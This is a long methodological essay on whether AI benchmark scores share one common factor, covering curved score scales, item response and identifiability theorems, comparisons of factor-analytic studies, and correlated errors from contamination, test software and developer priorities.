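Psychologists ran into this problem in 1941, when Guilford analysed ten subtests of pitch discrimination that differed only in how far apart the two tones were, from 30 cycles per second down to 0.5. According to *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*, a note on the study, Guilford found three factors. Loadings on the largest fell steadily as the task got harder, while loadings on the other two were highest at differences of 2 to 5 and 5 to 12 cycles. Guilford could not explain the factors but accepted them as distinct abilities.

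Ferguson objected in the same year that questions of widely different difficulty would give more than one factor even if they all measured the same thing. McDonald recounts the debate that followed. Wherry and Gaylord blamed the correlation coefficient and recommended tetrachoric correlations, which assume that a normally distributed quantity lies behind each right or wrong answer and estimate how those quantities correlate. These became the usual remedy. *Comparative Accuracy of Five Indices of Dimensionality of Binary Items* describes them as part of the standard method, because ordinary correlations between right-or-wrong answers produce factors for difficulty level. But Carroll and Gourlay found conditions in which tetrachoric correlations produce such factors too.

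Gibson later traced the extra factors to curved relationships between tests and a single ability. McDonald turned this into a procedure and applied it to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns. He found a second factor on which the subtests' loadings were a linear function of their average scores. This second factor turned out to be the squared term of a single factor.

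McDonald's method can also distinguish a curved relationship from a separate ability. If the second factor reflects only curvature, each individual's position on it depends only on their position on the first, so plotting one against the other gives a curve once the axes are suitably rotated. The points scatter if the abilities are separate. The curve might be hard to see with a few noisy AI benchmarks, but the plot is more informative than a count of factors.

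A factor that separates easy from hard tests can be real. McDonald allows that easy and hard tasks may differ in kind, and suggests Guilford's pitch tests as a possible example. Similarly, a factor that separates old, easy AI benchmarks from new, hard ones could reflect curvature, but it could also arise because the new benchmarks require long chains of reasoning that the old ones did not.

The problem is worst when analysts work with individual questions. The Personality Project, a psychology teaching site, simulated nine right-or-wrong questions from a single factor, and none of the 36 correlations between them exceeded 0.23. According to its slides, questions of similar difficulty correlate more highly. The psychologist O'Connor warns against using such data with one common method for choosing the number of factors, since factors may appear merely because some questions have similar distributions.

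### Straightening the scores

If scores follow the logistic curve, the simplest fix is to convert each score to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is linear in capability. Scores of 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% become approximately 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The usual factor analysis can then use the logits.

But logits magnify small differences near 0% and 100%. On a 200-question benchmark, the 101st correct answer raises the logit by 0.02, while the 199th raises it by 0.70, 35 times as much. A perfect score has an infinite logit, so the analyst needs a rule for handling it.

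The analyst must also know where the floor and ceiling are. Suppose an AI system scores 30% on a four-option test. Its logit is −0.85 if the analyst ignores guessing, but −2.64 if the scale starts at 25%, the score expected from random guessing. If 5% of the answer key is wrong and the true ceiling is 95%, a score of 93% has a logit of 3.84 instead of 2.59. Benchmark designers can calculate the guessing floor, but often nobody knows how many answers in the key are wrong.

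An item response model fits the S-shaped curve directly, so the scores don't need to be converted first. It gives each question or benchmark a difficulty and usually a slope, and estimates these together with every system's capability. If it treats each score as a count of correct answers, it also accounts for how chance error changes along the curve. It can then handle a perfect score, provided the system has imperfect scores elsewhere. The model still needs a separate error term for a specific skill.

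In *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*, Cui and Xu (2026) study a broad family of such models, including the linear and logistic ones. With one factor, only the scale of the factor and its loadings remains undetermined. But the analyst must choose the shape of the curve in advance, and responses must be independent given the factors.

Rank correlations require no choice of curve. They use only the order of the systems on each benchmark, so stretching or compressing the scores has no effect. They are not quite products of loadings, though. If the scores in the running example are normally distributed, the rank correlations are 0.70 for A and B, 0.61 for A and C, and 0.54 for B and C. The triad formula then gives A a reliability of 0.79 instead of 0.81. The analyst can correct this by converting each rank correlation back first:

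correlation = 2 × sin(π × rank correlation / 6)

The conversion from rank correlations is exact if each score could be rescaled, without reordering the systems, so that the scores are jointly normal. For a few dozen AI systems with moderately curved scores, converted rank correlations seem a good default. They do not help much with saturated benchmarks, because the order of systems that all score 97% to 99% is largely due to chance.

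None of these repairs can straighten the relationships in every possible set of scores. McDonald points out that n tests have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise relationships. Ten benchmarks therefore have 45, with only ten transformations, one per benchmark, to straighten them. Failure to straighten them all suggests that something other than curvature is wrong.

### Three measurements without linearity

Three benchmarks can be enough even if the analyst doesn't know the shape of any curve, but this requires stronger assumptions about the errors and much more data. The argument is easiest to follow when each benchmark has only two results, pass and fail, and there are only two classes of AI system.

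Suppose that half of all systems are strong and half are weak. Strong systems pass benchmarks 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and weak systems with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Within each class, the results are independent. The analyst sees only how often each combination of results occurs.

| Results on benchmarks 1 and 3 | Share of all systems | Share that also pass benchmark 2 |
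|---|---|---|
| Pass 1, pass 3 | 0.28 | 0.219 |
| Pass 1, fail 3 | 0.27 | 0.171 |
| Fail 1, pass 3 | 0.07 | 0.036 |
| Fail 1, fail 3 | 0.38 | 0.124 |

The analyst arranges each column of shares as a two-by-two matrix, with benchmark 1 in the rows and benchmark 3 in the columns. Multiplying the matrix for systems that pass benchmark 2 by the inverse of the matrix for all systems removes benchmark 3, much as division removes unwanted loadings in the triad formula. The result is

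R = [0.814, −0.129; 0.057, 0.286]

with a semicolon between the rows. Multiplying R by the column (0.9, 0.1) gives 0.8 times the same column, and multiplying it by (0.2, 0.8) gives 0.3 times that column. These columns are the eigenvectors of R, and no others have this property, apart from multiples of these two. They contain the pass and fail rates of each class on benchmark 1, and the multipliers, 0.8 and 0.3, are the pass rates on benchmark 2. The size of each class and its pass rate on benchmark 3 then follow from the original shares.

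*Instrumental Variable Treatment of Nonclassical Measurement Error Models* (Hu and Schennach, 2008) extends this argument to continuous scores and continuous capability. Its theorem applies to three scores x₁, x₂ and x₃ with bounded probability densities, under four further conditions.

- Given capability, the three scores are independent of one another.
- Two different distributions of capability never produce the same distribution of x₁. Likewise, if the analyst averages the distributions of x₃ given x₁ over two different distributions of x₁, the results are never the same.
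- At any two different levels of capability, the distributions of x₂ differ.
- Some known measure of location, such as the mean, median or mode, of the distribution of x₁ at each level of capability equals that level.

If all of these conditions hold, the joint distribution of the three scores determines the distribution of capability and the distribution of each score at every level of capability. The curves may have any shape that meets them, and the size of the errors may vary with capability.

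Each condition has a counterpart in the pass-or-fail example. Independence lets the analyst write the shares within each class as products. The condition on x₁ and x₃ replaces the requirement that the matrix have an inverse. The condition on x₂ keeps the multipliers distinct, because the eigenvectors would be ambiguous if two classes had the same pass rate on benchmark 2. The condition on location fixes the scale, because the eigenvectors alone do not show which level of capability each one belongs to.

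When capability has only a limited number of levels, an earlier theorem by Kruskal (1977) applies. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, state it for r classes and three variables with a finite number of values, such as bands of scores. For each benchmark, they put the r classes' distributions in the rows of a matrix. Its Kruskal rank I is the largest number such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If every class has some members, results are independent within classes, and

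I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

then the size of every class and all its distributions are identified, except for the labels of the classes. With two classes, the condition means that the classes must differ on all three benchmarks. With three classes, pass-or-fail results are too coarse to meet it, because each rank is at most 2 and the sum has to be at least 8. Three bands per benchmark are enough if each class's distribution is not a combination of the others.

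Allman and colleagues then remove the need for bands. Three or more continuous scores identify r classes if, on every benchmark, the score distributions of the r classes are linearly independent. Two scores are not enough, even for two classes. By combining pass-or-fail questions into three groups, they also show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 questions, where the brackets mean rounding up, identify the classes except at special parameter values that have probability zero. For example, seven questions are enough for eight classes. All these results assume that the analyst knows the number of classes.

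Dropping linearity therefore requires a stronger independence assumption. The linear model requires only uncorrelated errors, as McDonald notes. Suppose some AI systems have unusually large errors on both A and B, but the signs of the two errors are unrelated. The errors are then uncorrelated, and the triad formula still works. But a large error on A makes a large error on B more likely, so the scores are not independent given capability, and neither theorem applies.

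The theorems also assume that the joint distribution of the scores is known exactly. Sorting the scores on three benchmarks into five bands each gives 125 combinations, and 100 AI systems would leave many of them empty. An analyst with so little data has to assume a curve relating scores to capability. The theorems show that this assumption would be unnecessary with enough data, even with only three benchmarks.

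### Do equal steps mean equal gains in capability?

Choosing another benchmark to set the unit of capability multiplies the whole scale by a constant if scores are linear, but if they are curved, it also changes which gaps look large. Suppose two benchmarks follow the logistic curve, and the hard one is two units more difficult than the easy one.

| Step in capability | Points gained on the easy benchmark | Points gained on the hard benchmark |
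|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 23 | 15 |
| 1 to 2 | 15 | 23 |
| 2 to 3 | 7 | 23 |

If the analyst applies Hu and Schennach's condition by setting capability equal to the average score on the easy benchmark, the first step is about three times as large as the last. If the analyst uses the hard benchmark instead, the first step is smaller than the last. Both scales fit the data equally well because, as Schennach explains, one can always change the curves and the distribution of the unobserved quantity in ways that exactly cancel out.

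In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing scale of AI capability has meaningful intervals. On Lewis's account, the apparent intervals in an item response model come from the curve the analyst chose. If each benchmark may have its own rising curve, the data determine the order of AI systems but not the distances between them. Lewis compares this with the psychologist Joel Michell's objection that psychometricians build quantity into their models instead of discovering it.

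Benchmark scores appear to provide little evidence about which curve relates capability to score. When Ho and colleagues replaced their S-shaped logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line explained 86.8% of the variance in scores, compared with 86.4% for the original. But on the straight line, a rise in score from 88% to 95% represents less than a third of the capability gain of a rise from 50% to 73%, while on the logistic curve the two gains are equal.

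That comparison exaggerates the disagreement because it uses only one benchmark. If the same systems have also taken a harder benchmark on which they score near 50%, both curves are nearly straight in that range and will give similar distances. The intervals are least trustworthy where few benchmarks give mid-range scores, for instance among the strongest systems.

A shared curve also has consequences that data can contradict, so it is more than a convention. In the Rasch model, all questions follow logistic curves with the same slope, so one more unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, about 2.7, on every question. Squaring the capability scale would destroy this property, so only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Sometimes a curve does not fit the data. For example, Lewis notes that chess ratings switched from the normal curve to the logistic because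 weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted.

Lewis accepts that the Rasch model provides intervals, but objects that they measure success at answering the questions, which may not be proportional to what people mean by capability. This objection applies to any scale built from test scores. A second objection is that most models, including the one behind the ECI, let slopes differ between benchmarks, so one unit does not have the same effect on every benchmark. The size of this problem depends on how much the slopes vary, which analysts can check.

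Comparing capability estimates with an outside measure gives only limited evidence about whether their scale is linear. Ho and colleagues compared their estimates with time horizons, the human completion times of tasks that AI systems can complete at a given success rate. Capability was roughly linear in the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85, and each additional unit of capability multiplied the horizon by about 40. This supports the scale if equal gains in capability mean equal multiples of task length, but if they mean equal numbers of extra minutes, the scale is badly compressed at the top.

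Lewis shows how strange the second choice would be. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes at a 50% success rate, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that upgrade was a larger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, but on a logarithmic scale it was only 1.3 doublings. The logarithm seems far more sensible, but that judgement comes from people's existing ideas about capability, not from the scores.

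Stretching the scale doesn't change how AI systems rank. Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI values and the systems' ranks on the index, so many graphs would look much the same if they plotted ranks instead. Claims that progress has sped up or slowed down depend more on the scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was about 1 unit, compared with 0.6 between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggest that frequent releases made the later progress less noticeable, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable because data were sparse. Lewis thinks the intervals are artefacts of the model. An analyst who wants to claim that one jump was larger than another should at least check that the claim still holds with a different curve and a different set of benchmarks.

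## Do the benchmark scores of AI systems share one common factor?

AI systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlations among 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between categories. (A later passage on the same page swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake, since the page concludes that correlations are "nearly as high" between categories as within them.)

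These correlations rule out the assumption, which *AI Cartography* (2026) attributes to many leaderboards, that each benchmark measures an unrelated ability. But the gap between 0.79 and 0.68 suggests that benchmarks in the same category share something beyond what all the benchmarks have in common. If each category had its own ability and all the benchmarks were equally noisy, the ratio of the two medians would put the correlation between abilities at about 0.86. With that correlation, rankings by two different abilities would disagree on the order of about one in six pairs of AI systems. This estimate is rough because some of the correlations may come from as few as five AI systems.

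### Components and factors

Many of the figures quoted for AI systems come from principal component analysis, not factor analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of standardised scores that has the largest possible variance when the squared weights add up to 1. It summarises the scores together with their errors. As Kearns explains, an analyst who treats components as capabilities assumes that benchmarks have no errors of their own. Factor analysis gives each benchmark its own error variance, so the common factor has to explain only the correlations between benchmarks.

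The difference is easy to see in the running example, where the correct loadings are known.

| Benchmark | Loading on the factor | Loading on the first component | True error variance | Variance the component leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The first component accounts for 76% of the total variance, but capability accounts for only 65%. The component also makes C look almost as good a measure of capability as A, because the component includes C's error and therefore correlates more strongly with C. Nor do the component loadings reproduce the correlations, since the loadings for A and B multiply to 0.79 and the correlation between A and B is 0.72. The two methods give closer results as benchmarks are added. With 20 benchmarks like B, the component would account for 66% of the variance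 and the factor for 64%.

Small samples inflate the first component's share of the variance further. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in the scores of 19 AI systems on five benchmarks. When Krakauer split the systems by release date and used four of the benchmarks, the share fell from 92% among eight systems released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four systems are too few to confirm a second factor. Four unrelated benchmarks given to four systems would typically produce a first component of about 60%, so the 64% figure is barely distinguishable from noise.

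Krakauer also removed the first component from the five benchmarks and found that the correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24. He interprets the negative correlations as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But the component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each AI system's remainders must add up to nearly zero, and some have to be low if others are high. With exactly equal weights and equal remaining variances, the average correlation would be −0.25 whatever the benchmarks measured. The two pairs of benchmarks that stayed clearly positively correlated are better evidence of specialised abilities. MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) correlated 0.59, and GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (short programming tasks) correlated 0.53.

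### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 AI systems on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of tests. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together, the factors explained 82% of the variance, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

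The three-factor model fitted poorly, with a Tucker–Lewis index of 0.61. This index compares a statistical model's fit with that of a model in which no scores correlate, and analysts usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. A second, Bayesian analysis grouped the tasks in much the same way, but it used the same data, so it could not make up for the small sample. The reasoning factor is especially fragile. Two closely related OpenAI systems scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, and no other system scored above 1.04. The two account for about four fifths of the variation in the reasoning scores, so the factor may mostly reflect whatever set them apart from the other 27.

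The language modelling factor is more convincing. Systems trained to follow instructions tended to score lower on it (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on reasoning (0.44). Later studies mostly left out tests of next-word prediction, so they had little chance of finding this factor.

Ruan and colleagues (2024), whose work Kearns describes, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 AI systems on seven benchmarks. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the first three together for 96.7%. If the seven benchmarks were about equally good measures of one common factor, that factor would account for about 77% of the variance. Ruan and colleagues wanted to predict performance on other tasks, and components can be useful for that even if none of them cleanly measures an ability.

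### Recent evidence for one factor

Newer and larger collections of scores also have one dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 AI systems on ten widely used benchmarks with principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis that separates out error variance. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. If the one-factor model is right, error makes up 25% of the variance on average and at most about 42% for any one benchmark. A weighted score from the ten benchmarks would then have a reliability of about 0.97.

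Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined twelve benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. Four of them imitate paid professional work or tasks that require software tools. The main analysis used 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the same AI system can appear several times at different reasoning settings. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores. The four work-related benchmarks did not form a separate factor, even though their designers meant them to measure something different from academic tests.

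Both studies used parallel analysis to choose the number of factors, and both retained one factor. Parallel analysis computes the eigenvalues of the observed correlations, which are the variances of the successive components, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data of the same size.

### Two abilities can look like one

Benchmarks can reflect two abilities even when the first factor is large and parallel analysis keeps only one factor. Suppose five benchmarks reflect one ability and five reflect another, all with loadings of 0.9, and the two abilities have a correlation of 0.8. The benchmarks' correlations are then 0.81 within each group and 0.65 between groups.

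The first component accounts for 75% of the variance. A single fitted factor explains 72%, and every benchmark has a loading of 0.85 on it. The second component has an eigenvalue of 1.0, while random scores for 156 AI systems would give a second eigenvalue of about 1.3, so parallel analysis would usually discard the second component. These results look much like those of Haznitrama and colleagues. Yet about one in five pairs of AI systems would rank in opposite orders on the two abilities.

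The mistake would also change the noise estimates, because what counts as noise again depends on which benchmarks are in the set. If an analyst applies the triad formula to one benchmark and two others from its own group, the first benchmark's estimated error variance is 0.19. If the two others are from the other group, the estimate is 0.48.

A test of fit would easily detect the second ability. With two benchmarks from each group, one tetrad product is 0.66 and the other two are 0.42, whereas a single factor would make all three equal. Parallel analysis therefore does not replace checking whether the factors it keeps reproduce the correlations.

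Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that one factor was not enough to explain the benchmark scores. They removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 AI systems on a public leaderboard, which left 591. The average correlation between the twelve tests was 0.73. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but the one-factor model had a Tucker–Lewis index of only 0.814. Using two factors raised the index only to 0.870, and one test had a loading of 1.07, which Ilić and Gignac took as a sign that the solution was unstable.

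The model they finally accepted had a fit index of 0.977. It had a general factor behind all twelve tests, a second factor for knowledge and reading, and three pairs of tests with correlated errors. They added one of those pairs after seeing which change would most improve the fit. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, with loadings from 0.64 to 0.96.

This is good evidence for a strong general factor and against the assumption that this factor explains every correlation. But nine of the twelve tests consisted of questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that using such similar tests may have inflated the general factor. The similarity may also explain why they had to allow correlated errors, for example between the tests of European and American history.

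### Why studies find different numbers of factors

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 AI systems on 44 tasks and found eight factors, the most of any study compared here. They include general language understanding, document reading, specialist knowledge, and graduate-level reasoning. The next table lists this result with the others, ordered by number of tests.

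| Study | AI systems | Tests | How the number of factors was chosen | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 (later 2) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalues above 1, and 85% of variance | 8 |

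The studies with ten or twelve tests initially found one factor, and those with more tests found several, as one would expect if AI systems have several related abilities. An ability that only one benchmark reflects cannot appear as a factor, because it becomes part of that benchmark's error, and ten benchmarks from many different fields rarely include a second one that reflects it. The number of AI systems also affects how many factors a study finds. With thousands of systems, as in Kearns's data, the eigenvalues of random data stay close to 1, so parallel analysis can keep smaller factors.

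The number of factors found also depends on the rule for counting them. Maimon and colleagues partly relied on Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Random scores for 60 AI systems on 44 unrelated tests would produce about 18 eigenvalues above 1, so finding eight factors is not surprising. Some of the eight are also weak. The factor for social and ethical judgement has a highest loading of 0.38, so it explains at most about 14% of the variance on any test.

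Most of the eight factors, however, reappeared in similar form when Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the AI systems, and when they left out one task at a time. A few unusual systems are therefore unlikely to have created them. But the method required the factors to be uncorrelated, so if a general ability raised every score, the method would have to split that ability among the eight. The analysis therefore does not show whether a general factor underlies them.

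The distribution of the scores can also affect how dominant the first factor appears. Kearns analysed 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. On the raw scores, the first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, which is the variance that all the factors together explain. After a logit transformation that allowed for guessing, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, and the statistical model fitted better. Kearns's preferred model also includes the size of each AI system, but the dominant factor split even without it.

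So straightening curved scores does not always reduce the number of important factors. The split also doesn't prove that there are two equally important abilities, because an analyst with several factors can rotate them, replacing them with other combinations that fit equally well, and each rotation divides the variance differently. Kearns's 72% isn't comparable with the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found, because theirs is a share of the total variance, not the common variance. A single extracted factor always accounts for 100% of the common variance.

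The strength of the common factor also depends on how much the AI systems differ in capability. Suppose an analyst applies the three benchmarks from the running example to a group of systems whose capabilities have half the standard deviation, while the error variances stay the same. The correlation between A and B falls from 0.72 to 0.40, and the share of variance that capability explains falls from 65% to 34%, even though the benchmarks are the same and no new ability affects the scores.

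Benchmarks differ in the range of AI systems they cover. Epoch AI points out that one of its measures, METR's time horizons, covers systems from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Another, Fiction.liveBench, covers only systems released since December 2024. Systems as far apart as GPT-2 XL and Claude Opus 4.5 will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. A weaker common factor among recent systems may therefore just mean that they are closer together in capability, but it could also mean that developers have begun to specialise. Comparing covariances in fixed units, as well as correlations, would help distinguish these explanations.

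### Should abilities be defined in advance?

The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, argues that factor analysis is the wrong way to find the abilities of AI systems. Factors describe differences within a collection of systems, so an ability that every system has, or that none has, cannot become a factor. For example, today's leading systems all need to spell, but a basic spelling test might not show how they differ. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) makes a similar point and treats the number of factors an analyst can detect as a lower limit on the number of abilities.

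The ADeLe Team also objects that the tests have to be diverse. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover human abilities, while collections of AI benchmarks often lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues may have found something that such collections miss. They gave ten AI systems a multiple-choice test of abstract patterns in images, and the scores correlated only 0.09 with the systems' average on eleven standard benchmarks. Ten systems are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

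These objections are sound if the aim is to list everything AI systems can do, but they matter less for measuring how systems differ on a given set of benchmarks. The noise in those benchmarks can be estimated even if the systems share many other abilities. However, the result describes only the capability that varies among the systems tested, and the next generation of systems may vary in a different capability.

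In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues define 18 abilities in advance instead of extracting factors. These abilities include attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning, and knowledge of different sciences. A rubric describes how much of each ability a question demands. The team compares these demands with a system's results to build a profile of the system, then uses the profile to predict its success on new questions.

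The approach can also show what a benchmark measures. The team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are claimed to measure with those their questions require, and found no overlap for nine. This is a reason for caution about Epoch AI's categories. If some benchmarks are in the wrong category, correlations within categories will look too low relative to correlations between categories, and the underlying abilities will seem more alike than they are.

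The method predicted fairly well whether a system would answer individual questions correctly, even on kinds of tasks that were new to it. Given one question that a system answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method assigned the first a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 50% for guessing.

The ADeLe Team concludes that one dimension has limited power to predict and explain performance. But success at predicting answers does not show how many dimensions AI systems differ on. Questions can differ in 18 ways even if every system that is better at one ability is better at all the others. Knowing a question's demands would still help predict whether a system can answer it, because those demands indicate how hard the question is. A fairer test would compare the 18-ability profile with a single capability score that uses the same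 information about the questions.

The one-factor model allows for "jagged" performance, with surprising failures beside impressive successes, although the team also considers such performance inconsistent with the belief that AI systems have only one to three abilities. On benchmark B in the running example, 36% of the variance is unrelated to the common factor, and much of that could be lasting strengths and weaknesses.

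Zhu tested more directly whether extra factors help by predicting each work-related benchmark's scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using either one factor or three. Linear methods predicted best, and using them, three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037 compared with one (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the benchmark's variance is 1. Three factors also better predicted the eight benchmarks that were not work-related, so the additional information was not specific to professional work.

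The gain is real but small, and it reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which can follow curved relationships. Part of the gain may therefore come from curved relationships in the scores, which can appear as a second factor in a linear analysis.

A simple summary also matches human preferences better. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous AI systems and vote for the better one. Across 13 systems, Maimon and colleagues found that a plain average of the task scores had a rank correlation of about 0.86 with the Arena ratings, compared with 0.73 for the average of their eight skill scores. They argue that voters reward confident, fluent answers more than precision or difficult reasoning, so the ratings reflect only some of what matters. That is a fair objection to using the ratings as a measure of overall capability. A single score may be enough to predict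 which system people will generally prefer, but someone choosing a system to check legal documents has good reason to look at the separate abilities.

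## Are the errors of different AI benchmarks independent?

The triad formula requires both a strong common factor and uncorrelated errors on the three benchmarks, but errors on AI benchmarks are often correlated. Developers choose what to train for, benchmark designers reuse one another's material, and testers run several benchmarks with the same software. Each of these choices can help some AI systems more than others on more than one benchmark.

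Suppose that a share q of AI systems has an advantage unrelated to capability, which raises their scores by d₁ standard deviations on benchmark 1 and d₂ on benchmark 2. The advantage adds this much to the correlation between the two benchmarks:

error covariance = q(1 − q) × d₁ × d₂

If a quarter of systems gain half a standard deviation on both A and B in the running example, the covariance between the two benchmarks' errors is 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.047. The estimated reliability of A then rises from 0.81 to 0.86, and that of C falls from 0.49 to 0.46. An advantage that every system has to the same degree adds no covariance, because q(1 − q) is zero when the share of systems that gain, q, is 1. If the same systems gain on one benchmark and lose on the other, the covariance is negative.

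### Shared questions, training data and test software

Designers often build new benchmarks from old ones. MMLU-Pro is a harder extension of MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 especially difficult tasks from BIG-bench. An index that includes both a benchmark and another built from it counts some of the same material twice.

Copied questions have little effect by themselves, though. Suppose A and B have 200 questions each, 50 of them in common, and a system has a 70% chance of getting each one right. Luck on the common questions adds 50 × 0.7 × 0.3 / (200 × 200), or about 2.6 squared percentage points, to the covariance of the two scores. With standard deviations of 20 and 15 points, this adds only 0.009 to the correlation. The multiple-choice skill in the earlier example added 0.10, and would do so even if the benchmarks had no questions in common.

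Training data can contain a test's answers or similar material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces an AI system released in September 2026, reports that the system scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. According to noze's company blog post, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, the score fell to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Familiarity with past vulnerabilities may not explain the whole drop, because the rebuilt benchmark may also be harder.

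Contamination of a single benchmark is part of that benchmark's error, but it becomes a shared error when the same systems have seen the answers to several benchmarks. This seems likely, because a developer who filters one published benchmark out of the training data will probably filter out others too, and a careless developer will let many in. Only systems trained after two benchmarks appeared can have seen both. Newer systems also tend to be more capable, so some of their gain from contamination will look like capability.

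The software that surrounds an AI system during a test can affect its score as much as the system itself does. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reported that ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider. On a benchmark with a standard deviation of 15 points, like B, that difference would be about 2.5 standard deviations.

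Comparisons between developers often mix such setups. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding software. Ho and colleagues note that the scores Epoch AI collects from outside sources generally do not come from the same agent software for every system. A developer with good software will therefore tend to score higher on every benchmark that allows that software.

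Using the same software for every system makes the comparison fairer but does not make the errors independent. Some systems will suit the software better than others, and if a tester uses it for several benchmarks, the badly suited systems lose points on all of them. Similarly, if one language model marks the answers on two benchmarks and gives higher marks to a particular developer's style, that developer's systems have positive errors on both.

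### What developers train for

Ho and colleagues predicted each system's score on each benchmark from a single capability value, then looked for benchmarks where the predictions failed. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks systems to fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini systems did better than predicted and several Claude systems did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks that involve images.

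The word "weak" is fair, because these two benchmarks were chosen out of 38 for their failed predictions. Differences in agent software could also explain part of the pattern on SWE-bench Verified. A system can do unexpectedly well on one benchmark without any errors being correlated. The triad formula is unreliable only if the same systems also do unexpectedly well, or badly, on a second benchmark.

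A component analysis can find such patterns. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies one to benchmarks created since 2023 and AI systems with at least eight scores. The first component captures about half the variance and gives similar positive weights to the main benchmarks. In a parallel analysis, the second component was barely larger than random data would produce. These are the second component's largest weights.

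| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

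The five highest-scoring systems on this component are all Claude systems, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore named it "Claudiness", and suggests that Anthropic has deliberately made its systems good at working as agents, without investing similarly in advanced mathematics.

A borderline component can still affect the noise estimates. If the scores were standardised, a component that reaches the threshold of a parallel analysis has a variance above 1, so it raises the correlation between The Agent Company and OSUniverse by at least 0.42 × 0.37 = 0.16 and lowers the correlation between The Agent Company and VideoMME by at least 0.42 × 0.35 = 0.15. Both amounts are larger than the 0.10 that more than halved benchmark C's weight.

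The way Epoch AI filled in missing scores may have exaggerated the component. It replaced each missing score with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar systems. The systems most similar to a Claude system are often other Claude systems, so this would carry one system's strengths into the filled-in scores of others in its family. The threshold was also too low unless the random data had the same gaps, filled in the same way.

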